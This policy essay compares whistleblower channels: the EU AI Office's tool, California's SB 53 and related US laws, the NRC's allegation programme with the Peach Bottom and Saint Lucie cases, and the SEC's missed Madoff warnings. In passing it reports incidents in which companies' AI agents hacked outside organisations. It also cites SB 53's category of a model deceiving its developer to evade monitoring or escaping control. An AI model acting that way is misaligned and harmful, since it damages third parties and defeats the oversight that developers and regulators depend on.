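It can be hard to tell whether a report belongs with the Office or with a national authority. PPC Land found that the complaints tool's page listed fewer exceptions to the Office's remit than the law does. The list omitted systems that financial institutions provide, so someone at a bank could wrongly conclude that her report belonged with the Office. According to AIWI, the Office will refer reports outside its remit to the appropriate national channel. This helps only if the country has such a channel, and Ireland had not yet designated a recipient for disclosures about AI when Koivula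 and Koch wrote their overview.

### What has followed so far

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to GPAI providers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set concerned security, external model evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

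The safety requests arose at least partly from incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged publicly, so the Office did not need an insider to learn of them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links the requests to these incidents, in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. The Office had reportedly found the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. It may also have trouble acting on what it finds. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

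No investigation, fine or request for information is publicly known to have followed a tip through the whistleblower tool, and no count of the reports it has received appears to be public. This is weak evidence about how much people use the tool, because if the Office announced that a tip had prompted a request, the company would start looking for the person who sent it. Publishing an annual total of reports received and closed would carry much less risk of exposing a whistleblower.

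AIWI welcomed the channel but cautioned that AIWI could not verify the confidentiality protections in practice and that the Office had yet to prove it could enforce the law. The Commission has since added staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports an expansion of the Office by 38. The amended AI Act requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but this is subject to the ordinary budget process, so the Act doesn't guarantee a particular number of posts. Limiting access to three people helps keep a whistleblower's name secret, but those three could struggle to meet the Office's deadlines if many reports arrived at once.

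## California's SB 53 and other US laws on AI reports

California's SB 53 does not require the state's attorney general to respond to whistleblowers, whereas the EU's AI Office has promised to respond by set dates. The California law applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its whistleblower chapter protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, but its requirements apply mainly to their employers.

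### What the attorney general must do with a report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no duty to acknowledge an employee's report, investigate it, give reasons for dropping it or tell the employee what happened. It does not expressly require the attorney general to read the report.

The same law does require a different body, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), to review some reports. OES receives reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. It "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" those from members of the public. The law has no equivalent provision for employee reports to the attorney general, so no one is required to read an employee's report of what a company left out of its own account of an incident.

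The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the employee's confidentiality, although the attorney general must protect it in the annual report described below. SB 53 does not require the office to remove the employee's name before passing on the report, though a careful office would.

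Under an earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, companies would have sent their incident reports to the attorney general, who also receives whistleblower reports. The final law sends the two kinds of report to different offices. If the test run that the engineer reported missing involved a model the company uses internally, OES would hold the summary that omits the run, and the attorney general would hold her report. OES must limit access to such summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The attorney general's lawyers could probably show that need, but the law does not require anyone to compare the two documents.

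A covered employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority, but this may achieve little for an AI report. If the employee alleges a breach of SB 53, the appropriate authority is the attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's civil penalties, so the office may keep the call. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, there may be no authority with a clear mandate to receive the referral.

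Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, so a local prosecutor cannot bring the case if the attorney general ignores the report. The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the attorney general would need another legal basis to penalise it.

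### The annual report

The attorney general has one clear duty under SB 53 concerning reports from covered employees. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the California Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the employee reports reviewed since the last one. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports that agencies owe, lists no filing yet, as expected before the first deadline.

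The word "reviewed" considerably weakens this duty, because the attorney general does not have to review every report. If the office received 40 reports in a year and reviewed 15, it could give figures for only those 15. Legislators could not tell whether few employees had come forward or the office had read few reports. OES's own annual report also covers only the incidents it has reviewed, but OES must review every incident report that a developer submits, so its figures should eventually include all of those reports.

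SB 53 also does not define "reviewed", which could mean that a lawyer has opened the report or that the attorney general's office has finished assessing it. The law does not specify which figures the attorney general must give, so a single total might satisfy it. A useful account would at least separate the reports received from those closed and those that led to action.

Even a willing attorney general could struggle to publish much detail, because the annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, an employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count is probably out of date, but the group is still small enough that a line about two reports on biological weapons testing could start a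 search for the people who made them. This is a good reason to group the figures broadly, but the annual report can still include the total number of reports received.

### What the company owes the same employee

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give whistleblowers more feedback than the state has to give. Each developer must have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company poses a catastrophic danger or has broken the law. The company must then tell the employee each month how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.

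| Obligation under SB 53 | Large developer, for an internal report | Attorney general, for a covered employee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anonymous reports | Yes | Not required |
| Investigate | Implied by the duty to give updates on the investigation | Not required |
| Update the employee | Every month | Not required |
| Inform those in charge | Disclosures and responses go to officers and directors at least quarterly | Anonymised information on reviewed reports goes to the Legislature and governor annually |

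If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive the quarterly updates about the accusation. LawAI praises the quarterly updates because they let the board oversee the reporting process, and the monthly ones because they let the employee see whether the company is taking her seriously and report outside it if necessary. The monthly updates could also give her useful evidence. If the company tells the engineer in March that a software fault explains the alarming run, and in May that it never looked for a fault, she can take both messages to the attorney general.

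The internal process also has weaknesses. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not define "reasonable", so a company might let its in-house lawyers run the process even though they owe their duty to the company. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists to be protected from retaliation. She could therefore use the process properly, lose her anonymity and not be covered by that protection.

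An employee may still be able to enforce the company's duty to update her, since a court can award attorney's fees to a plaintiff who wins a case over a violation of the section containing that duty. SB 53 gives her no comparable claim against an attorney general who never replies.

Legislators had some reason to require more of the company than of the state, since the company has the test logs and can stop using a dangerous model at once. But employees often report to the state because they don't believe what the company has told them, and the law doesn't guarantee that the state will answer them.

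### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she probably qualifies. LawAI considers the definition ambiguous for many other employees. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one could cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

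California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law, including a violation of SB 53, even if SB 53 does not cover them. The engineer's colleague in the sales department could therefore report that the company had misled the state, but might not be protected if he reported only that the model was dangerous. The attorney general's annual figures would also omit his report, because they include only reports from covered employees.

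Legislators removed protections for contractors from the bill shortly before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes made to address opposition, along with the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, later indicated that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, add that legislators cut protections for outside organisations that evaluate models. Non-disclosure agreements can stop these organisations from taking concerns to a regulator. Without the audits, the state depends more on insiders to check what companies tell it, but the law protects fewer insiders than the earlier version of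 the bill would have.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, nor would a cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out. It fears that employees will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a new kind of danger meets the threshold.

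Tech Policy Press makes a similar criticism but partly overstates it. It argues that people should be able to report concerns before they result in death, injury or other serious harm. But an employee's coverage depends on her job, not on whether an incident has occurred, and she can report a catastrophic danger before it harms anyone. The article also omits the fourth type of critical safety incident, which requires no injury. In this type, a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk.

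### Confidentiality, public records and going public

Under the provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the attorney general must keep information from a hotline call confidential during the initial review, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI and Tech Policy Press both criticise the lack of a confidentiality rule for employees who report to the attorney general, which is not quite right for the hotline. But the provision covers calls to the hotline, so an engineer who sends her evidence by post may not benefit from it. It also covers only the initial review, and SB 53 adds no rule for the later stage when investigators question the company, which may be when the risk of exposure is greatest.

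The Legislature said it exempted covered employees' reports from public-records requests because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense for a report that explains how to get weapons advice from a model, but the exemption applies to all covered employees' reports in full and has no expiry date.

In 2015, before SB 53, the attorney general refused a National Law Review writer's request for information about the hotline, citing the confidentiality rule. The writer objected that the office had left out the words limiting that rule to the initial review. For covered employees' reports on AI, the attorney general can now rely on SB 53's exemption instead. That exemption applies to the reports themselves, so a journalist might still be able to get a count of how many the office has received.

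An employee who gets no reply also has less freedom to go public than she would under the EU Directive. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. The engineer could take her report to a federal authority, but she would not gain any new right just because the attorney general did not reply.

### What the attorney general has set up

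The attorney general does not appear to have opened a separate channel or issued guidance for employees of AI companies. These employees can use the general hotline, whose number appears in a workplace notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations.

Ganz and Koch report that the California Attorney General's office announced plans to hire an AI expert. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing a Reuters interview with Attorney General Rob Bonta, describes a programme to strengthen the office's in-house knowledge of AI. In the interview, Bonta discussed chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors or give them instructions about suicide, and an investigation into sexualised images produced by xAI's chatbot. Staff who specialise in these problems will not necessarily be able to judge whether a weapons test was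 run properly.

Mondaq's legal briefing *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* found that OES had also not yet released its official system for reporting incidents, though it had published interim contact details. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) treats the triage of information about AI incidents as one of the design choices California still has to make. Michael Chen, who contributed to the report, has since joined OES and should bring it some expertise.

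Employees at AI companies may doubt that any of these offices would handle their reports well. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organisation, AIWI, in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not state how many people responded, and employees who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, a unanimous result is a bad sign for a law that depends on employees to report problems.

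### How much discretion a prosecutor needs

Ganz and Koch want the attorney general to adopt secure anonymous channels, strong confidentiality policies and protocols for timely responses. The office could introduce all of these without new legislation. They also hope OES will use SB 53 to set detailed requirements for companies' risk assessments, so that less of the burden falls on whistleblowers. The statute offers little support for this, because it requires OES to create a way to submit summaries but does not expressly let OES decide what they contain, and it allows the developer to propose its own reasonable schedule.

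A stronger duty to respond would create some difficulties for a prosecutor. If the engineer who made the report had to testify against her employer, the company's lawyers could ask what officials had told her and suggest that it had influenced her account. Detailed feedback could also leak and warn the company that investigators were about to request its logs. A fixed deadline for every report might pull lawyers away from a strong case to answer weak reports. The attorney general generally needs a violation to bring a case, so a duty to investigate every alleged danger could commit the office to long technical inquiries that it had no power to act on.

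These are good reasons to let the attorney general decide which cases to bring and how much to reveal about them, but much weaker reasons to leave a report unread or unacknowledged. A short acknowledgment reveals nothing about an investigation, and SB 53's duty to review does not require OES to take any particular action afterwards. The Legislature could have given the attorney general the same duty without restricting enforcement decisions.

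### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, according to Ziosi. New York's law is the RAISE Act, which WXXI News reported in October 2026 will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' is SB 315. The common approach is to make companies disclose how they manage risk and let the state check their claims, which does not settle what an agency owes an employee who reports one of those companies. SB 53 does not require agencies to respond to such reports, so the other two laws' similarity to it is not evidence that they do.

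New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some respects. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. These provisions make it safer to report to the state's attorney general, who has publicly asked AI workers for tips. Neither the provisions nor the request requires the office to investigate the tips it receives.

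Senator Charles Grassley proposed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in November 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a possible violation or an AI security vulnerability in good faith. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage for a report to be protected, and it would void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration. None of these provisions requires the agency that receives a report to review it or reply. If Congress passed the bill in this form, agencies could receive more reports about AI but would have no new obligation to deal with them.

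Congress could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Ganz and Koch warn that a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would take away insiders' ability to speak up. A moratorium that covered SB 53 could also end the attorney general's duty to account for the reports each year.

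## How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles allegations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, has long had to judge technical safety concerns when the accused company holds most of the evidence. It calls such a concern an "allegation" and the person who raises it an "alleger". Its staff follow Management Directive 8.8, published with a handbook as the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024). The directive specifies what officials must do with a report in far more detail than the EU Whistleblower Directive or SB 53. But it is only an internal procedure, and the agency can change it between revisions by issuing interim memoranda.

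### What counts as an allegation

The NRC defines an allegation as an assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in an activity it regulates that has not yet been established as valid. It accepts any concern that fits this definition, even if the concern does not describe a violation. The directive gives the example of a plant where workers are afraid to raise safety problems. No regulation forbids this, so the NRC cannot issue a notice of violation, but it evaluates the concern because frightened workers may keep quiet about faults. An AI regulator with the same rule could look into the engineer's alarming test run before anyone knew whether her employer had broken the law.

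Any NRC employee may receive an allegation, and staff may also recognise one in a newspaper or on social media. New employees normally have training in recognising and receiving allegations within 30 days of starting. The NRC accepts anonymous concerns but refuses "off-the-record" information, and staff must tell anyone who offers such information that the agency acts on everything it receives.

The definition excludes complaints about the NRC's own staff, which go to its inspector general. If a company has already entered a problem in its corrective action programme (its system for recording and fixing faults), the problem counts as an allegation only if the alleger can say why the company has not handled it properly or will not. Under such a rule, an engineer whose employer had already opened an internal review of the missing run would have to explain what was wrong with that review.

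### The first month

An employee who receives an allegation should write it down and send it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days. The coordinator opens a file and convenes an allegation review board, which decides how the agency will respond. A senior manager chairs the board, which also includes at least the coordinator and one other official from the responsible office. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if the alleger reports deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation.

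| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Receiving employee sends the allegation to a coordinator | 5 calendar days |
| Review board first meets | Normally within 30 days of receipt |
| NRC sends an acknowledgment letter | Normally within 30 days of receipt |
| NRC sends a status letter if the case is still open | Normally at least every 180 days |
| Board reviews an unresolved case | At 6 months, then about every 4 months |
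| NRC replies to an alleger who disputes the outcome | Normally within 30 days |

Staff generally do not check whether an allegation is true, or discuss it with the company, until the board has met, so a routine concern may wait a month before anyone begins an inquiry. But managers can act at once if there is an "overriding safety issue", meaning an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. The board then meets as soon as it can to confirm their actions and plan any further steps.

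The NRC takes longer to acknowledge a concern than the seven days the EU Directive allows, but its letter contains more. Staff restate the alleger's concerns and say whether they are considering asking the company about them, so an alleger they have misunderstood can correct them early. The board also revisits old cases, a step with no equivalent in Article 11 of the Directive. Managers must look again at a technical concern that has stalled, although they may skip the review if the only open questions are with investigators or another agency.

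### What the board can order

The board first considers how serious each concern is for safety. It can then send inspectors to the site or have NRC specialists do a technical review. It can also send the company a request for information, a letter asking the company to examine the concern and reply in writing. If the alleger describes a deliberate violation or careless disregard of the rules, the board can ask the NRC's Office of Investigations to gather testimony and documents. The board refers matters outside the NRC's jurisdiction to other agencies. It can combine any of these steps.

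Staff track each concern within an allegation separately and cannot close the allegation until they have dealt with every concern. A board handling the AI engineer's report this way would probably ask specialists whether the model was dangerous and ask investigators whether someone had deliberately left out the alarming run. Even if the specialists found the model safe, the question about the company's honesty would remain open.

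The NRC requires the board to record who attended, how serious they considered each concern, what they told staff to do and the basis for every decision. These records matter because the board has wide discretion over how much effort to spend on a case. If it chooses a letter to the company over an inspection, a later board or an inspector general can use the record to compare that choice with what officials knew at the time.

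The board also gives each investigation a high, normal or low priority, and the Office of Investigations may end a case partly because it lacks the resources to continue. Staff can then close the matter if a senior official decides that neither more work nor enforcement is warranted. The NRC therefore has to assess every allegation, but it does not have to investigate every one in full.

### What the alleger learns

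Staff may close a concern only after deciding whether it is valid, or after the board and the coordinator conclude there is too little information to tell. The alleger then receives a closure letter with the facts, the NRC's evaluation and its conclusion on each concern. If the NRC relied on a reply from the company, the letter should describe that reply and explain how staff checked it.

If an alleger objects that the NRC's answer is inadequate or wrong, the board must meet again, and the NRC should tell her what it has done in response. Officials who reconsider their own decision may be slow to see their mistake, but they do have to consider her objection and explain themselves. Article 11 of the EU Directive does not provide for this second review.

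For security reasons, the NRC limits what it tells an alleger. If a concern involves a weakness that might exist at many plants, the closure letter only repeats the concern and gives no details of the evaluation or conclusion, so the alleger cannot point out errors in the staff's reasoning. An AI regulator might need similar secrecy for a report that a model can help build a weapon, but the whistleblower then could not point out the regulator's errors either.

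### Sleeping guards at Peach Bottom

In March 2007 the NRC received a letter about guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* identifies the source as a former security manager for Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded the plant for its operator, Exelon. According to Krohn (2007), in *Closure of Allegation File Regarding Peach Bottom*, the writer alleged that guards worked excessive overtime, slept in their bullet-resistant enclosures and feared that Exelon would retaliate if they complained. He added that Exelon and the NRC knew about the sleeping but "didn't want to find out".

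The NRC's regional office referred the concerns to Exelon in April. Exelon replied on 30 May, and in August the office concluded that the concerns were not substantiated and closed the file. The writer had told the agency not to contact him "in any manner", according to the review board's record, NRC (2007). Staff therefore could not ask him which posts or shifts to watch. But according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that took up the case, he had already suggested a surprise inspection and the NRC chose not to make one.

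Kerry Beal, a guard, had also tried to report the problem. POGO's *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, an advocate's account, says that he told his supervisor in February 2007 and that his supervisors told him to be a team player. He later filmed ten guards asleep in a room at the plant when they should have been on duty. A report by the NRC's inspector general says that in September the New York television station WCBS gave the regional office a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom.

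The NRC then moved quickly. Its inspectors reached the plant on 21 September, according to *NRC Team Investigates Peach Bottom Security Information* (Dalton, 2007). Five days later, the review board took up the closed case again. On 27 September, the agency sent a security advisory to every reactor operator in the country. The NRC (2007) told Senator Specter that by November its resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, were making random, unannounced visits to guard posts, including at weekends. The former manager had proposed similar visits in the spring.

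Exelon also opened a second inquiry. In October, it told the NRC that its corporate lawyers were leading the investigation and had added outside specialists, after more than one person mentioned a video in the initial interviews. According to POGO, the NRC's inspector general later called the regional office's actions "inconsistent". POGO itself called them "incompetent". The case shows that an agency can ask a company about a problem, receive a reply and close the file while the problem continues, but one case cannot show how often companies give the NRC wrong answers.

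### How the rules on asking the company changed

The NRC (2008) told senators that an internal review had recommended improvements to its inspection and allegation processes in February 2008. A year later, POGO asked for changes to the directive, quoting its wording that still told staff to refer "as many allegations as possible to the licensee for action and response". The licensee is the company that holds the NRC licence. The 2024 version tells staff to request information from the licensee "whenever possible and appropriate", and in every case that involves an overriding safety issue. The NRC still prefers to ask the company, but it now limits when staff should do so and tells them to check the answer.

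Outside such emergencies, staff generally should not send a request that could expose the alleger or compromise an investigation. They should also avoid sending a request if the allegation concerns senior managers or the people who would receive it. The board should consider the alleger's views and how well the company has answered earlier requests. If an alleger has asked for no contact, the board can have staff try to reach her once more, partly to find out whether she objects to staff asking the company. At Peach Bottom, such a call might also have produced the details that the letter lacked.

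In its request, the NRC should tell the company what it expects of the company's inquiry, including the qualifications and independence of the people who carry it out. The company must explain how it chose the number of people to interview, which questions it asked and why any samples were large enough. NRC staff then review the reply, and their review "should include some alternate verification".

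Staff can satisfy that last requirement with an independent inspection, but also by confirming that the documents the company cites exist, reading recent inspection results or asking the company follow-up questions. At Peach Bottom, staff could have met it by confirming that Exelon had a sound procedure for keeping guards alert, without learning whether the guards were awake.

In its 2009 letter, POGO said the NRC should send companies as few allegations as possible. It argued that people usually go to the NRC because they have already tried the company or are afraid of it, and that a company has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own management. Unlike a company, the NRC can also issue subpoenas and question witnesses under oath. POGO added that many guards thought the industry controlled the NRC, and that independent inquiries would help change their minds and make it easier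 to keep allegers' names secret. It accepted that the company must be involved when there is immediate danger, and that its proposal would require more staff.

The NRC says it still asks the company about allegations because the company is primarily responsible for running the plant safely and can quickly reach the people, equipment and documents involved. The company can also fix a fault without waiting for the agency, and its reply helps the NRC see how the company treats employees' concerns.

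These reasons are convincing when an alleger reports a faulty valve, because the company can check the valve the same day and has good reason to repair it. They are much weaker when she says the company is hiding something, as the AI engineer does. An agency could demand the logs of both test runs without asking the company to judge whether it had misled the state. If senior managers had approved the summary that left out the alarming run, then under the NRC's own rule, an agency generally should not send them a request for information.

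### How many allegations the NRC confirms

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. The annual total has ranged from about 170 to 270 since 2020. An allegation typically contains one to three concerns. The number of concerns fell by 12 percent in 2024.

The total includes matters that companies report about themselves, which made up 48 percent of the concerns about wrongdoing, and some that NRC staff identify, so it is not a count of whistleblowers. It leaves out concerns about businesses that 39 states regulate under agreements with the NRC. In 2024 the NRC and its state partners reviewed 13 of these state programmes, which had received 182 allegations in a year. The reviewers examined 85 of these allegations and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately.

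Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about materials licensees, such as nuclear fuel plants and medical users of radioactive material. In 2024 the rates were 18 and 39 percent, though some of that year's materials concerns were still open.

Allegers can be right even when the NRC fails to confirm their concerns, as happened at Peach Bottom, so the low rate for reactors does not mean that four out of five were wrong. The NRC also accepts vague concerns that another agency might reject at the start, and some of these are impossible to check. Staff can also find that an alleger's facts are true but reveal no safety problem or violation, in which case the letter tells her that the NRC did not substantiate an inadequacy.

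The NRC does not explain why it confirms so many more concerns about materials. One possible reason is that some are easy to check because the evidence is public, unlike a reactor operator's records. In several recent years, the largest group of materials allegations concerned consumer products containing radioactive material, many of them sold online. In a presentation to state regulators, Hawkins (2025) describes how staff examine the item on sale and ask the website to remove the listing.

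The NRC's record on retaliation, which it calls discrimination, is harder to interpret. In 2024, 41 percent of these concerns at reactors included enough facts to suggest that the employer had punished someone for raising a safety issue. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 discrimination concerns, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. In 83 percent of the closed cases that had included enough facts, the alleger withdrew after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation.

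The NRC offers mediation before it investigates retaliation, and it normally drops the retaliation case if the alleger and employer settle. It still evaluates the underlying safety concern if the alleger says the employer has not resolved it. POGO complained in 2009 that some allegers had chosen mediation without realising that a settlement would end the NRC's involvement in their dispute with the employer.

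### The chilled work environment at Saint Lucie

The NRC also looks for patterns across allegations, because a sudden rise at one plant may mean workers no longer trust their managers. At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median for an operating plant was three. Ten of the concerns involved a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a perception that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns.

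An NRC inspection confirmed the problem in the operations department, whose staff run the reactors. After interviewing about 75 people there, the team concluded that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled work environment, in which most operators would not take nuclear safety concerns to their superiors. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from other departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns. Those 12 interviews alone would not have revealed the problem the allegers had described.

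The NRC followed up with inspections in December 2024 and March 2025, and the second found no new problems with the safety culture. The agency typically sends a "chilling effect letter" when it confirms that workers are reluctant to raise concerns and wants the company to correct the problem, but it sent none in 2024. The NRC does not explain why Saint Lucie did not receive one. It also closed all of the plant's discrimination concerns from that year as unsubstantiated, and a third of the people who raised them decided not to pursue them. Inspectors had therefore confirmed that operators were reluctant to speak up, but not that the company had punished anyone for doing so.

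A rise in allegations does not always indicate a chilled environment. At Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, on-site allegations rose from three to 11 in the same year. NRC inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the environment adequate.

### Whether the 2026 reforms have changed the programme

The allegation programme was still operating in mid-2026. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* (2026), with data through June, lists cases still under evaluation. The Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme, has published its separate report on enforcement in 2025. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports 71 escalated actions that year, compared with 73 in 2024. No allegation trends report for 2025 appears to be public. The NRC's *Allegations Annual Reports* page lists past editions through 2024,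 but the agency last updated it in July 2025, too early to include a report on 2025.

The rules may change. In August 2025, Hawkins told state regulators that the NRC was reviewing its allegation process "for efficiencies", and the agency does not appear to have announced the result. Its announcements of two other changes in 2026 do not mention allegations. In February it began a wider reorganisation that combines licensing and inspection work within each business area. It aimed to complete this by the end of September, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing* (2026). In March the NRC (2026) approved changes that it expects to cut the hours spent on baseline inspections, the routine checks that every plant receives, by 38 percent.

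The inspection cuts could still affect how well the NRC handles allegations. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, so workers can still approach an NRC official on site, as the former manager did at Peach Bottom. But staff may use recent inspection results to check a company's answer to an allegation, and fewer routine inspections will leave them with fewer results to use. The board can make up for this by ordering its own inspection, if the NRC still has inspectors available to do it.

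## The SEC and the warnings about Madoff

At Peach Bottom, the NRC accepted a company's answer and closed the file while the guards kept sleeping. The SEC made a similar mistake repeatedly over 16 years with Bernard Madoff, a respected New York broker who also managed money for funds, charities and individuals. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing investors with new investors' money instead of investment returns. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison. Senators put the amount he stole at $50 billion or more.

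Within days of the confession, the SEC's chairman asked its inspector general, H. David Kotz, to find out why staff had not believed earlier allegations against Madoff. Kotz's team searched about 3.7 million emails, questioned 122 people and reported its findings in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, known as OIG-509. Kotz (2009) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the SEC had enough information to uncover the fraud but never carried out a competent examination or investigation.

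### Six complaints in 16 years

Kotz counted six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008. His office noted that the count was arguably eight, because Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, submitted three versions of his complaint.

| Date | Source | Main allegation | SEC response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Information about a Madoff associate | An unregistered company sold "100%" safe investments and placed all the money with Madoff | Got the associate's customers their money back but did not investigate Madoff's own operation |
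| May 2000 and March 2001 | Markopolos | Madoff's strategy could not produce his returns | Dismissed both versions |
| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Nobody could copy Madoff's returns, and his options volume was doubtful | Began an examination from Washington more than six months later |
| April 2004 | Emails that SEC examiners found at another investment firm | Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading | Began an examination from New York eight months later |
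| October 2005 | Markopolos | Madoff was "highly likely" to be running a Ponzi scheme | Opened an enforcement investigation |
| October 2005 | An anonymous informant who had withdrawn over $5 million | Madoff might be running a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale" | Opened no separate examination or investigation |
| December 2006, again in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a late client's money with his firm's; the second letter added that he kept two sets of records | Opened no separate examination or investigation |

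The SEC's examiners inspect firms' records, while its Enforcement Division investigates possible violations and can bring cases. Together, they conducted three examinations and two investigations related to Madoff's investment business. The SEC also knew of two 2001 articles, in *Barron's* and the trade publication *MAR/Hedge*, that questioned his returns. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) found no evidence that examiners had assessed the articles' claims before more complaints arrived years later.

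### What Markopolos asked the staff to understand

Markopolos worked for Rampart, an investment firm whose marketing department wanted its own version of Madoff's product. He had managed similar strategies and did not believe anyone could achieve Madoff's results with them.

Madoff called his strategy a "split-strike conversion". He claimed to buy 30 to 35 large stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of big American companies. He also claimed to sell call options on the index, which pay their holder if it rises above a set level, and to buy put options, which pay if it falls below a set level. Selling the calls would give up part of any large gain, and buying the puts would limit his losses. *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*, a *MAR/Hedge* article now available from Institutional Investor, describes the result as a floor and a ceiling on the returns.

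A marketing document for a fund invested with Madoff claimed that the calls and the puts each matched the value of the stocks. An investor with $3 billion in stocks would therefore need calls on $3 billion worth of the index, and puts on the same amount. In files that he emailed to the agency in March 2001, the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), Markopolos compared these amounts with the open interest, meaning all the contracts outstanding on the Chicago exchange. Each contract covered $100 times the index, which closed at 776.75 on 2 May 2000:

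- Calls: 102,745 contracts × $100 × 776.75 = about $8.0 billion
- Puts: 122,731 contracts × $100 × 776.75 = about $9.5 billion

Markopolos estimated that Madoff had $3 billion to $7 billion or more in the strategy. Madoff would have needed about 38 percent of all the calls in existence and 31 percent of the puts at $3 billion, rising to 88 percent of the calls and 73 percent of the puts at $7 billion. Markopolos argued that other traders would have noticed such a large position and traded against it.

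This argument left open the possibility that Madoff bought his options privately. But in one of the emails that New York examiners found in 2004, the writer thought it inconceivable that Madoff could find anyone to take the other side of such large trades. By the end of 2005, the New York office had both the argument and this email.

Some of the evidence required no knowledge of options. Madoff reported losses in only three of 87 months, while the S&P 500, a broader stock index, fell in 26. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58 percent, and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30 percent.

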